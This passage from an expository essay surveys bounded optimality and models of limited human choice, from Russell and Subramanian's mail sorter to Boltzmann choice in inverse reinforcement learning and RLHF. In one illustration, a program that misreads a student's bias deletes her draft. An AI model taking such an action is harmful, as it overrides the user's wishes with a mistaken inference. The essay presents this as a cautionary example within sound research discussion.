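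Russell concludes that the idea of a rational action makes no sense for a limited agent. He says there is no answer to what an agent should do when it cannot calculate what it should do, so we can only ask how to configure it to do best on average. This goes further than the mathematics requires. We can still use a stronger chess program to show that a move was a blunder. But the blunder doesn't count against the weaker program's design if every change that would have prevented it would have lost more points in other games.

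Some moral philosophers made a similar change when they moved from judging single acts by their consequences to judging general rules. Russell and Subramanian note that this move was a response to conflict between individuals and society and had little to do with the difficulty of calculating. Russell and Subramanian's comparison with game theory is closer. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, their only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that a mostly cooperative equilibrium exists if each player must instead choose a simple machine with limited memory to play on their behalf. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the different result comes from limiting the available strategies.

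### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian worked out bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, with automated mail sorting as their example. The machine has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. Its program is a list of rules, in this case neural networks of different sizes. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected utility of the action it recommends. The machine runs the rules in order. When it has to act, it takes the action recommended by the highest-quality rule that has finished.

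If a correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and a misdirected one 0, a network's quality is the probability that it reads the postcode correctly. The machine can also reject a letter immediately, and the designer decides what that is worth. The machine receives a signal that the next letter is coming in time to act, so letters never jam.

The best program depends on the kind of time pressure. Suppose three rules have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds to run.

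- **Fixed deadline:** the best program is the single rule with the highest quality among those that finish in time. With six seconds available, it is the 5-second rule.
- **Fixed cost per second:** the best program is the single rule with the highest quality after subtracting the cost of its running time. If each second costs 0.05, it is the 7-second rule, which nets 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35.
- **Random deadline:** the best program may be a sequence, because a quick rule gives the machine something to fall back on if the deadline comes early.

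The value of a sequence under a random deadline is easy to calculate if its rules are in order of increasing quality. Each rule adds its improvement on the rule before it, multiplied by the probability that it finishes before the deadline. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time between 0 and 10 seconds. If the machine runs all three rules, they finish after 2, 7 and 14 seconds, and the value is

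$$V = 0.2 \times 0.8 + (0.5 - 0.2) \times 0.3 + (0.7 - 0.5) \times 0 = 0.25$$

The table gives the values of all the possible programs and shows how these values change if the 2-second rule is more accurate or the machine is faster.

| Rules in the program | Value | If the 2-second rule had quality 0.3 | If the machine were twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 5-second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
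| 7-second | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| 2-second, 5-second | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| 2-second, 7-second | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.455 |
| 5-second, 7-second | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| All three | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.435 |

A designer who cared only about the quality of the eventual answer would install the 7-second rule, which gives the best answers but is worth only 0.21 because it finishes in time in just 30% of cases. The 5-second rule alone is worth 0.25, as much as the full sequence. Running the 2-second rule first gives the machine an answer three seconds earlier but delays the better answer by two seconds, and with these numbers the two effects cancel. If the 2-second rule had quality 0.3, running it first would raise the value to 0.30, more than any single rule is worth.

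With 40 rules, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences in order of quality. Russell and Subramanian's method avoids checking them all by filling in a table with the best value of any sequence that ends with a given rule at a given time. It calculates each entry from earlier ones. For 40 rules with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, this takes on the order of 1.3 million steps.

They tested the method in a simulation with 40 such networks, assuming that a network running for *t* seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − *e*<sup>−0.9*t*</sup>, which is 59% after one second and 99% after five. The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage was larger when the gaps between letters varied more. The real sorting machine that inspired the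 example used a single network. A sequence could improve it by more or less than 7%, because that figure depends on the assumed accuracy curve.

The designer also needs to know how good each rule is. Russell and Subramanian prove a limit on the loss caused by errors in learning the rules and estimating their quality. If each learned rule is within ε of the best possible rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within ε′ of the truth, the resulting program falls short of the best one by at most ε + 2ε′. This guarantee holds with high probability, given enough training examples. With errors of 0.03 and 0.01, the loss is at most 0.05. The second error counts twice because the designer may overrate the chosen sequence and underrate a better one.

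### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality is fragile. If a programmer finds a slightly quicker way to multiply by two, the old program may no longer be the best, although nothing important about its design was wrong. Computer scientists avoid this problem in the study of algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian did the same with asymptotic bounded optimality, which requires a program to match every other program once it has a machine that is faster by some constant factor *k*:

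$$V^*(l, kM, n) \ge V^*(l', M, n) \quad \text{for every program } l' \text{ and every } n > n_0$$

In this formula, *n* measures the complexity of the environment, and *V*\* is the program's value in the worst environment of that complexity. A program that meets the condition is "basically along the right lines", as they put it, and needs only faster hardware. They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because extra time doesn't help a program that has to meet a deadline. The usual definition of an optimal algorithm is a special case in which only correct answers have value, and earlier correct answers are worth more.

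The looser definition allows a single program to suit every kind of time pressure. This universal program runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then for four, eight and so on. With the three rules above, it does nothing at first, runs the 2-second rule twice and then runs the 7-second rule. On a machine four times as fast, it produces the quick answer after 0.5 seconds and the best answer after 2.75. Its value there with the random deadline is about 0.55, compared with 0.25 for the best program on the original machine. The universal program is worth only 0.16 on the original machine, so a designer who knows the deadline's distribution and cannot buy a faster machine should not use it.

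The factor of four comes from the doubling. Runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds end after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds, so just before 15 seconds have passed, the longest finished run is 4 seconds, slightly more than a quarter of the elapsed time. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024) describes this guarantee, which Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein introduced in 1991, and notes that no schedule has a better one. According to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), only doubling schedules achieve it, under very mild assumptions. To reduce the factor, the designer needs some information about the deadline.

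The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal marks the deadline, the program stops at the signal. If each second instead reduces utility by a fixed amount, Russell and Subramanian give the program an aspiration level, set to the quality that the best program for that rate of loss would reach. The program is then a satisficer, since it stops once its result reaches that level, but the level is calculated from what is achievable.

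### Charging for computation

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) distinguishes theories that limit how much an agent can compute from theories in which computing lowers the agent's utility. Bounded optimality, as defined above, sets a limit. In the second approach, the agent chooses a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer program, and the machine's complexity, for example its running time, reduces the agent's utility.

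In an example from *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), someone is asked whether a number is prime and may pass instead of answering. Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10 and a pass earns 1, and half of the numbers are prime. Half of all the numbers are short, and testing one loses 2 points. The rest are long, and testing one loses 20. Testing every number yields 10 − 11 = −1 on average, and always passing yields 1. A program that tests short numbers and passes on long ones yields an average of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5.

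The charge covers everything the program does, including deciding whether a test is worthwhile, so there is no separate problem of deciding how to decide. But someone has to set the size of the charge. A charge is natural for a language model whose owner pays for each token, and a limit is more natural for a robot with a single chip.

### Finding the program

A best program exists, but designers may be unable to find it. The number of programs for the eight-megabyte computer has about 20 million digits, so no designer can test them all. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets a similar goal for agents that learn throughout their lives, which is to earn the highest average reward possible with a fixed amount of computation per time step. The paper concludes that an exact solution is probably intractable even for simple environments.

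Under bounded optimality, the designer does the optimizing that the agent could not. This helps because the designer can search before the agent has to act, and has to do so only once. But designers also have deadlines, and bounded optimality does not count the time they take. A post office that needs a sorting machine this year should not wait ten years for the best one. One could count the designer's time as well, but then someone would have to decide how long to spend on that calculation.

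Russell replies that researchers can start with very restricted machines and environments, solve the problem there and work upwards. The mail sorter shows that this can be done, but it is far from a general agent, since its programs are only lists of rules and each letter is a separate problem. Russell and Subramanian expected strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve when there are more programs to choose from. They wrote that their proposal to define AI as the study of bounded optimality "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

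Engineers now often automate part of the search for a good program. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) applies the four standards to software that builds machine-learning programs. More recently, researchers have had language models design other agents. In the usual procedure, described in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025), a model is given some earlier agents and their scores from an archive, writes a new agent, tests it on training examples and adds it to the archive. Repeating these steps can find the best agent tried so far, but doesn't guarantee that this agent is close to the best one the machine could run.

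*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) found that agents designing other agents often managed their own time badly. They rarely checked the time remaining, and many were still working when it ran out. A timeout mid-run could erase all the predictions made so far and leave nothing to submit. A mail sorter that starts with a quick rule and saves its answer avoids this kind of failure. The more successful designers spent longer thinking between tests, and some of the agents they built adjusted their work to the time available.

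### Dependence on the machine and the environment

The last column of the mail-sorting table shows that the best program depends on the machine. On the original machine, the 7-second rule is worth less than the 5-second rule, but on a machine twice as fast, no program beats the 7-second rule. The same is true on the original machine if the deadline falls within 20 seconds instead of 10. A program can therefore stop being the best when the owner buys a faster machine or when letters start to arrive more slowly.

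Russell and Subramanian speculated that asymptotically bounded-optimal designs would remain good over fairly wide changes in machine speed, except on machines so small that slight changes matter a great deal and on machines powerful enough to compute the perfectly rational choice. Dependence on the machine is hardly a fault in a standard for engineers, who have to build for particular hardware.

Dependence on the environment is more troubling, because the designer has to say how likely each environment is. Suppose sorting program A scores 0.90 in ordinary weeks but 0.10 in the Christmas rush, while program B scores 0.88 and 0.80. Program A has the better average only if less than about 2.8% of letters arrive in the rush. A designer who estimates 2% when the truth is 4% will therefore install program A, which does badly every December. The worst-case version of asymptotic bounded optimality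 needs no probabilities, but the designer still has to decide which environments to include.

Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI considers every environment that a computer could simulate, instead of a chosen few. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains, AIXI's ideal policy maximises expected reward over a mixture of these environments, but does not account for the agent's own computation. AIXI is therefore a version of perfect rationality. Hutter also considered limits on the length and running time of the agent's policies, which bring the theory closer to bounded optimality.

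An agent's limits can also change. Musslick and Masís (2023), in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, point out that people expand what they can do by learning, as when practice makes a task automatic and leaves attention free for another. They express this by making the agent's limits *B* at the next moment depend on its present thinking *c*, its present limits and its environment *E*:

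$$B_{t+1} = L(c_t, B_t, E)$$

An agent may then do best by performing worse now so that its limits are looser later. Musslick and Masís cite experiments in which rats gave up immediate rewards to learn faster. The original definition already covers much of this for a machine, because learning changes the machine's memory and the utility function scores the agent's whole history. The proofs about the mail sorter do not cover it, because in them the learning happens outside the agent, before it starts work. Russell and Subramanian recognised that an agent too small for its environment might never settle on one best program and might have to keep rewriting itself.

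The definition also assumes a fixed machine, so it does not fit an agent that can replace its own hardware. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a framework by Orseau and Ring in which the environment computes the agent and can give it a new program and new hardware at every step. The designer chooses only the first program, which has to fit the initial hardware because the best first program might otherwise be infinitely long. The framework removes the sharp line between the machine and the world, but it makes the best program even harder to find, because the designer has to foresee every later version of the agent.

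### The utility function that remains

Under bounded optimality, the designer chooses among programs instead of actions but still uses a utility function, so outcomes that have no common measure remain difficult to compare. In the mail sorter, somebody has to decide how bad it is to reject a letter compared with sending it to the wrong town. The one-second network is right 59% of the time, so the machine should never act on its answer if a rejected letter is worth 0.6, but acting on it is better than rejecting the letter if a rejection is worth 0.5.

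A designer who does not know exactly how much worse one error is than the other can still rule out some programs. If one program sorts more letters correctly than another, and rejects and misdirects fewer, it is better on any sensible valuation. But when one program misdirects fewer letters and the other rejects fewer, the designer needs to know how serious each error is. That judgement cannot be derived from bounded optimality, and if the designer gets it wrong, the chosen program will be optimal for the wrong task.

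## Models of limited human choice and their use in machines

A postal service that doesn't know how serious each sorting error is could try to learn this by watching its experienced staff, who sometimes guess at a smudged postcode and sometimes set the letter aside. If they always maximised expected utility, an observer could infer their utilities from their choices. People don't always do this, so a machine that learns goals from them also needs a model of how their choices depart from maximising expected utility. Psychologists disagree about whether these departures are errors, rules that suit particular environments, or sensible ways to save mental effort.

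### Departures as errors

Kahneman and Tversky compared people's judgements with the laws of probability and the expected-utility rule, looking for recurring differences. They attributed many of these differences to mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes mislead. In a 1983 study, they described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller.

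Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so this answer cannot be right. For any two claims,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

Kahneman and Tversky argued that the students had judged how closely each description resembled Linda instead of how likely it was to be true.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1997), in *Bounded Rationality: Models of Fast and Frugal Inference*, objected that such studies treat the correct answer as obvious and apply a rule of probability without considering the task's content. A student might take "probable" to mean "plausible", or take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she is not a feminist. Kahneman and Tversky had addressed the first possibility by asking people which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% still chose the feminist bank teller, which can never be the better bet.

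But people's answers depend heavily on how a question is worded. Kahneman and Tversky also asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In 65% of the answers, the second figure was higher. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. The error is real, but a model that gave everyone a fixed tendency to make it would predict badly. A machine can use a list of such errors only if it also has an account of when people make them.

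### Rules that suit their environment

Gigerenzer's alternative is ecological rationality, the view that a decision rule is rational to the extent that it succeeds in the environment where people use it. Simon's account of limited choice compared human rationality to a pair of scissors, with the chooser's abilities as one blade and the structure of the task as the other. Ecological rationality develops the part of that account about the structure of the task.

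Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested a rule called take-the-best on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The rule works as follows:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, check the most reliable cue, then the next most reliable, and so on.
3. Stop at the first cue that favours one city, and choose that city. If no cue does, guess.

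A cue's reliability is how often it points to the larger city when it distinguishes between the two. Having a football team in the top division, for instance, points to the larger city in 87% of those cases. Suppose someone comparing Hamburg with Cologne believes that neither is the national capital, and that both have hosted exhibitions, have top-division teams and lie on the Intercity railway. The next cue is whether a city is a state capital. Hamburg is and Cologne isn't, so she correctly chooses Hamburg. She stops there, so later cues can't change her answer, even though the next one, a one-letter code on number plates, favours Cologne.

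Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognised from none to all of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and who knew between 0% and 100% of the facts about the cities they recognised. They created 500 simulated people for each combination and had each one judge which city was larger in all 3,403 pairs. Recognised cities were larger than unrecognised ones about 80% of the time, matching the rate in a survey of 26 Chicago students. The rival methods used every available fact. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, also used the cities' real populations to calculate how much weight to give each kind of fact.

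| Method | Correct answers, all levels of knowledge | Correct answers, all facts known about recognised cities |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 65.8% | 69.1% |
| Weighted count of favourable cues | 65.8% | 69.3% |
| Multiple regression | 65.7% | 69.4% |
| Simple count of favourable cues | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Take-the-best with cues in random order | 64.7% | 67.4% |
| Weighted sum of favourable and unfavourable cues | 62.3% | 62.5% |

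Take-the-best matched regression while looking up an average of 5.9 facts per question instead of 20. Much of its success came from recognition. Someone who recognises half the cities and knows nothing else about them can use recognition in about half of the pairs. If recognition gives the right answer in 80% of those pairs and they guess on the rest, they will be right 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% of the time. The method in the last row did badly because it often chose an unrecognised city, about which it had no unfavourable facts. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein made it always choose the recognised city, its disadvantage disappeared.

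The contest shows that a simple rule can do as well as a thorough one in one real environment. The simulation assumed that people use the rule and did not test whether they do. Regression was applied only to cities in the data used to set its weights, so the contest did not test how well either method handles new cases.

*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) raises the broader objection that researchers can add a new heuristic whenever the existing ones fail to explain some behaviour, so no observation need ever refute the approach. To avoid this, a theory has to specify in advance which heuristic people will use in which situation. Gigerenzer and Goldstein have a good case that a mind need not weigh all its information to do well, but the contest still relied on an ordinary standard of success, the share of correct answers.

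### Departures as savings of effort

*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies the value of computation to human minds, and proposes to explain human thinking as the best use of limited mental resources. A researcher describes the problem and the mental operations available, works out which strategy does best after accounting for the resources those operations use, and compares that strategy with what people do.

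Edward Vul, Griffiths and two colleagues gave an influential example in *One and Done?* (2014). In the guessing game that Simon described, people who see 70% Xs guess X about 70% of the time, though always guessing X would win more often. They would do this if they recalled one earlier symbol at random and guessed it again. Recalling more symbols and going with the majority would be more accurate but slower. Suppose a person plays a series of different games, and any proportion of Xs is equally likely in each. Suppose also that recalling a symbol takes one second and the rest of each decision takes ten.

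| Symbols recalled | Correct guesses | Correct guesses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 218 |
| 3 | 70.0% | 194 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 171 |

Even unlimited recall would raise accuracy only to 75%. On these assumptions, recalling a single memory gives the most correct guesses per hour unless the rest of the decision takes more than 39 seconds. The calculation is less convincing for one long game with the same symbols, because a player could notice once that X is more common and guess it from then on.

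Experiments on anchoring, people's tendency to keep numerical estimates too close to the first number they consider, provide more direct evidence. In 2018 Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues varied the penalties for delay and inaccuracy. Participants moved further from the first number when the penalty for inaccuracy was higher, and less far when the penalty for delay was higher. An account that treats anchoring simply as an error does not predict this.

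The main criticism is that researchers can choose the resource limits after seeing the data, as economists can when they call a satisficer an optimiser. In a commentary, Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020) wrote that the approach "fails to constrain what counts as a constraint", so that explanations in different areas of psychology often have no limits in common. In the guessing game, for example, if people behaved as though they recalled three symbols, a researcher could make that optimal by assuming that the rest of the decision takes between 39 and 95 times as long as recalling one. The anchoring experiments are less open to this criticism because the researchers varied the costs themselves. Some behaviour is also hard to explain as saving effort. Stopping too soon could explain why a person adjusts a belief too little after seeing evidence against it, but not why the person becomes more certain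 of it.

### A charge for departing from habit

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, combine utility and a penalty for deliberation in a single formula. To avoid the regress of metalevel rationality, they imagine an agent that runs out of resources unpredictably and has to act on whatever it has worked out so far. An outside observer can then describe its choice as the best trade-off between utility and the penalty, although the agent never calculated that trade-off.

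To find the charge, they treat deliberation as a random search that narrows many candidates down to a small target. If a fraction *p* of the candidates lie in the target, the search takes 1/*p* looks on average. They assume that the charge varies continuously with *p* alone, that smaller targets cost more, and that narrowing the candidates in two stages costs the sum of the stages:

$$f(pq) = f(p) + f(q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(p) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\ln p$$

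Only a logarithm satisfies these conditions. The positive number β sets the exchange rate between utility and information. Now let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that the agent chooses option *x* by default, before deliberating, and *P*(*x*) the probability afterwards. The agent's choices should maximise

$$F(P) = \sum_x P(x)\,U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The first sum is expected utility. The second is zero if the agent keeps to its default behaviour and grows as the agent departs from that behaviour.

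At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another must leave *F* unchanged. Adding a little probability to *x* changes *F* at the rate

$$U(x) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} + 1\right]$$

so this must be the same for every option. Solving for *P*, and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives

$$P(x) = \frac{Q(x)\,e^{\beta U(x)}}{\sum_y Q(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}}$$

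If all options are equally likely by default, *Q* cancels out, and the result is Boltzmann choice, in which an agent chooses better options more often but not always. The formula comes from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann used it for the probabilities of states with different energies. For two options with utilities 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the better one is

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + 1}$$

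With β = 1 this is 2.718/3.718, so the agent chooses the better option 73% of the time. With β = 5 it is 148.4/149.4, or over 99%. The next table compares these probabilities with those for an agent that chooses at random and one that always chooses the better option.

| Probability of the better option | Expected utility | Net of the charge, β = 1 | Net of the charge, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
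| 73.1% | 0.731 | 0.620 | 0.709 |
| 99.3% | 0.993 | 0.340 | 0.863 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.307 | 0.861 |

At β = 0 the agent follows its habits, and as β grows it approaches perfect rationality. If habit alone would lead it to choose the worse of two options 90% of the time, it chooses the better one 23% of the time when β = 1 and 94% of the time when β = 5.

An agent can choose in this way without comparing all its options. In Ortega and colleagues' method, the agent draws a candidate from its default distribution and accepts it with a probability that depends on its value. If it rejects the candidate, it draws again. In the example with β = 1, it always accepts the option worth 1 and accepts the option worth 0 about 37% of the time, so it ends up choosing the better option the same 73% of the time. This is a form of satisficing, and the number of candidates the agent inspects depends on how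 common good options are, not on the total number of options.

The weakest part of the theory is its logarithmic penalty for search. The penalty for finding a one-in-a-million option is only twice that for finding a one-in-a-thousand option, though a random search takes a thousand times as long. The penalty therefore doesn't fit a house seller who pays for every look. Ortega and colleagues also assume that a single number can represent every limit on the agent, from lack of time to lack of memory.

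Results also depend on how the modeller divides up the options. Suppose a taxi is worth 1 and a bus 0, and β = 1, so that a traveller takes the taxi 73% of the time. If the bus company paints half its buses red, and the modeller treats red and blue buses as separate options, each as likely by default as the taxi, the taxi's share falls to 58%. Giving the taxi a default probability of one half restores the original figure, but the modeller has to know that the colour doesn't matter to the traveller.

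### Learning goals from imperfect choices

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from someone's behaviour instead of learning how to behave from a given reward. Boltzmann choice is useful here because it allows for mistakes. Suppose a program considers it equally likely that a traveller values the taxi at 1 and the bus at 0, or the other way round. She takes the taxi on four trips out of five. The odds that she prefers the taxi are then

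$$e^{\beta(4-1)} : 1$$

With β = 1 the odds are about 20 to 1, and with β = 5 they are over 3 million to 1. A program that overestimates how reliably people choose will therefore be far too confident about what they want.

Developers use the same model when they train chatbots on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a number *r* that fits their choices:

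$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. If people prefer answer 1 in 73% of comparisons, β times the difference in reward must be 1. The difference could be 1 with β = 1, or 0.2 with β = 5. Comparisons determine only the product, so developers usually set β to a constant.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the formula both to demonstrations of a task and to a person's decision to switch a robot off, which it treats as a choice between the robot halting and carrying on. If halting is better by 2 and β = 1, the person will switch the robot off 88% of the time, so a robot that is still running has some evidence, but not proof, that its plan is acceptable. According to *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), Boltzmann choice is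 the most common model of human feedback. It misses some of how people decide, but it reflects that they make more mistakes when two options are close in value.

Boltzmann choice assumes that people are always more likely to choose the better option, so it leads to wrong inferences about anyone who repeatedly makes the same mistake. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, loses sleep over it and still misses the deadline. People know that students underestimate such tasks, but a program that models only random mistakes cannot infer whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later. A program that assumes the wrong bias may do worse. If it attributes the late nights to a preference for immediate rewards, it may infer that the student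 enjoys writing at night and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

### Goals and biases that fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that the problem goes deeper than choosing the wrong bias. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into behaviour π. An observer sees only the result:

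$$p(R) = \pi$$

Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. If a traveller always takes the taxi, for example, several explanations fit.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To arrive early | She picks the best way to get what she wants |
| To arrive late | She picks the worst way to get what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She takes taxis whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what she does | She does whatever is most rewarding at the moment |

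Any reward function fits her behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, since one can define each pair to match her behaviour in all of them. Asking her doesn't help by itself either, because her answer is also behaviour, and to interpret it the observer has to assume that she is honest and knows what she wants. A program that only predicts her trips can use any of the four explanations. A program that is supposed to help her needs the right one, because it should hurry if the first is right and go slowly if the second is.

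When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing both the reward and the planner, as in the second row, adds almost nothing to the program's length. The explanations in the last two rows need little more than a description of the behaviour, so they are close to the simplest available in any reasonable programming language.

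Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer. For example, it would have to specify separately how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay for wine and for chocolate. A strong reply is that human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to generate it might be through the person's real goals and biases. A similar argument would count against physics, since one could replace the laws of nature with a single law that everything happens as it does. The sensible explanation could therefore be the shortest, but simplicity would still not be a safe guide. The reversed explanation would be only a few symbols longer, and such a small difference is a poor basis for deciding whether someone wants to arrive early or late.

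People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation, which they call normative assumptions. One is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want. Resource-rational analysis might supply others by treating planners as more likely if they make good use of a limited mind. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and point out that the approach assumes human goals are roughly those of evolution.

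### Tests of richer models

Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn people's biases if it was given some assumptions. They simulated people navigating a grid of rewards and hazards with biases such as overconfidence or looking only a few steps ahead. In one version, the program first saw some tasks where it knew the person's goal, learned how the person planned, and then used this to infer unknown goals. In another, it assumed that the person was close to optimal. Both versions assumed that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. Learning the bias sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the program needed a neural network to imitate planning, and the harm from the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

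Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, kept the Boltzmann formula but gave each comparison its own β. A language model estimates the probability *D* that the preferred answer reflects a bias, and then

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

Here θ is a threshold and *k* sets how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and *k* = 10, a preference with a 20% chance of bias gets β = 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05.

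They tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biases, using simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. With a fixed β, a reward model that fits these labels rates the biased answer higher by (ln 3)/β. Changing β alters the size of this lead but never reverses it. With the two values above, however, three biased labels have a combined weight of about 0.14, against 0.95 for the single correct one.

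| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Fixed β, three biased labels to one correct | 1.8% |
| Varying β, three biased labels to one correct | 67.6% |
| Fixed β, equal numbers of each | 47.9% |
| Varying β, equal numbers of each | 82.7% |

The size of the improvement depends on the judge's accuracy. On the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. On four types where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, it improved by at most one point. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because the method relies on somebody having already decided which answers were mistakes. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge where it had the direction wrong, and they chose the values of θ and *k* that best separated correct from biased answers.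 Real annotators may also have biases that nobody has labelled.

People can also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences. Suppose someone tries several kinds of film and eventually watches only thrillers. If the observer knows only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn that thrillers are her favourite but not how much she prefers them to comedies, because she would end up watching thrillers whether comedies were nearly as good or much worse. If she instead settles into Boltzmann choice with a known β, how often she still chooses comedies shows the size of her preference. With β = 1, choosing thrillers 73% of the time and comedies 27% means that thrillers are worth about 1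 unit more to her.

A systematic bias can also be informative. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole, with a larger reward in one direction and a smaller one in the other. A rational person moves away from the hole wherever the larger reward is, so the move doesn't show where it is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer that knows the person is an optimist learns more.

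### From a description of people to a norm for machines

*Normative and Descriptive Rationality* argues that AI researchers took their standard of rationality for machines from descriptions of how people reason, because they regarded human reasoning as the only accepted example of rationality and wanted machines whose behaviour users could understand and would not fear. This argument fits programs modelled on human problem solving. It fits expected utility and bounded optimality much less well, since neither is defined in terms of people, and people regularly violate expected utility. The paper acknowledges that some AI research, including work on AIXI, does not aim at human-like reasoning.

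A good description of how people choose would not by itself tell a designer what to build. Colombo (2020), in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality*, finds resource-rational analysis convincing as a method for studying the mind but not as a norm. Moving from description to norm is even harder to justify for machines, because their resources differ from ours. In the guessing game, suppose a machine needs a millionth of a second to recall a symbol and one second for the rest of the decision. It would make the most correct guesses per hour by recalling about 575 symbols each time, so copying the human strategy of recalling one would make it perform worse. Horter and colleagues make a similar point about language models, which do not share the time pressure that makes some human shortcuts worthwhile. These models have other limits, which may call for different shortcuts.

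Human heuristics are still a good source of designs to test. Gigerenzer and Goldstein mention a procedure that classified heart-attack patients as high or low risk using at most three yes-or-no questions, and was more accurate than statistical methods that used up to 19 variables. A machine should use such a procedure because it is accurate, and this would be true even if no doctor had ever reasoned that way. Designers may also prefer simple rules because people can understand them, but that doesn't justify copying human mistakes.

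A machine that serves people also needs a description of them to work out what they want. An assistant that plans journeys should allow for its user's tendency to underestimate travel times without making the same error. But it has to decide which of her choices are mistakes and which reflect her tastes, and it cannot determine this from her behaviour. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a program overrules what people say they prefer.

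One way to reduce this risk is to let the user decide. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* describes the economist Itzhak Gilboa's view that behaviour is rational for a person if she would not want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. By this test, Savage's first answer to the Allais choices was a mistake only because he later changed it. The assistant could likewise show its user how long her past journeys took and ask whether she wants to leave earlier. Her answer may still depend on how the assistant explains the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people changed their minds about the Allais choices after reading an argument for one side, and surveys in which question order changed what people said they valued.

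## Satisficing designs for imperfectly stated goals

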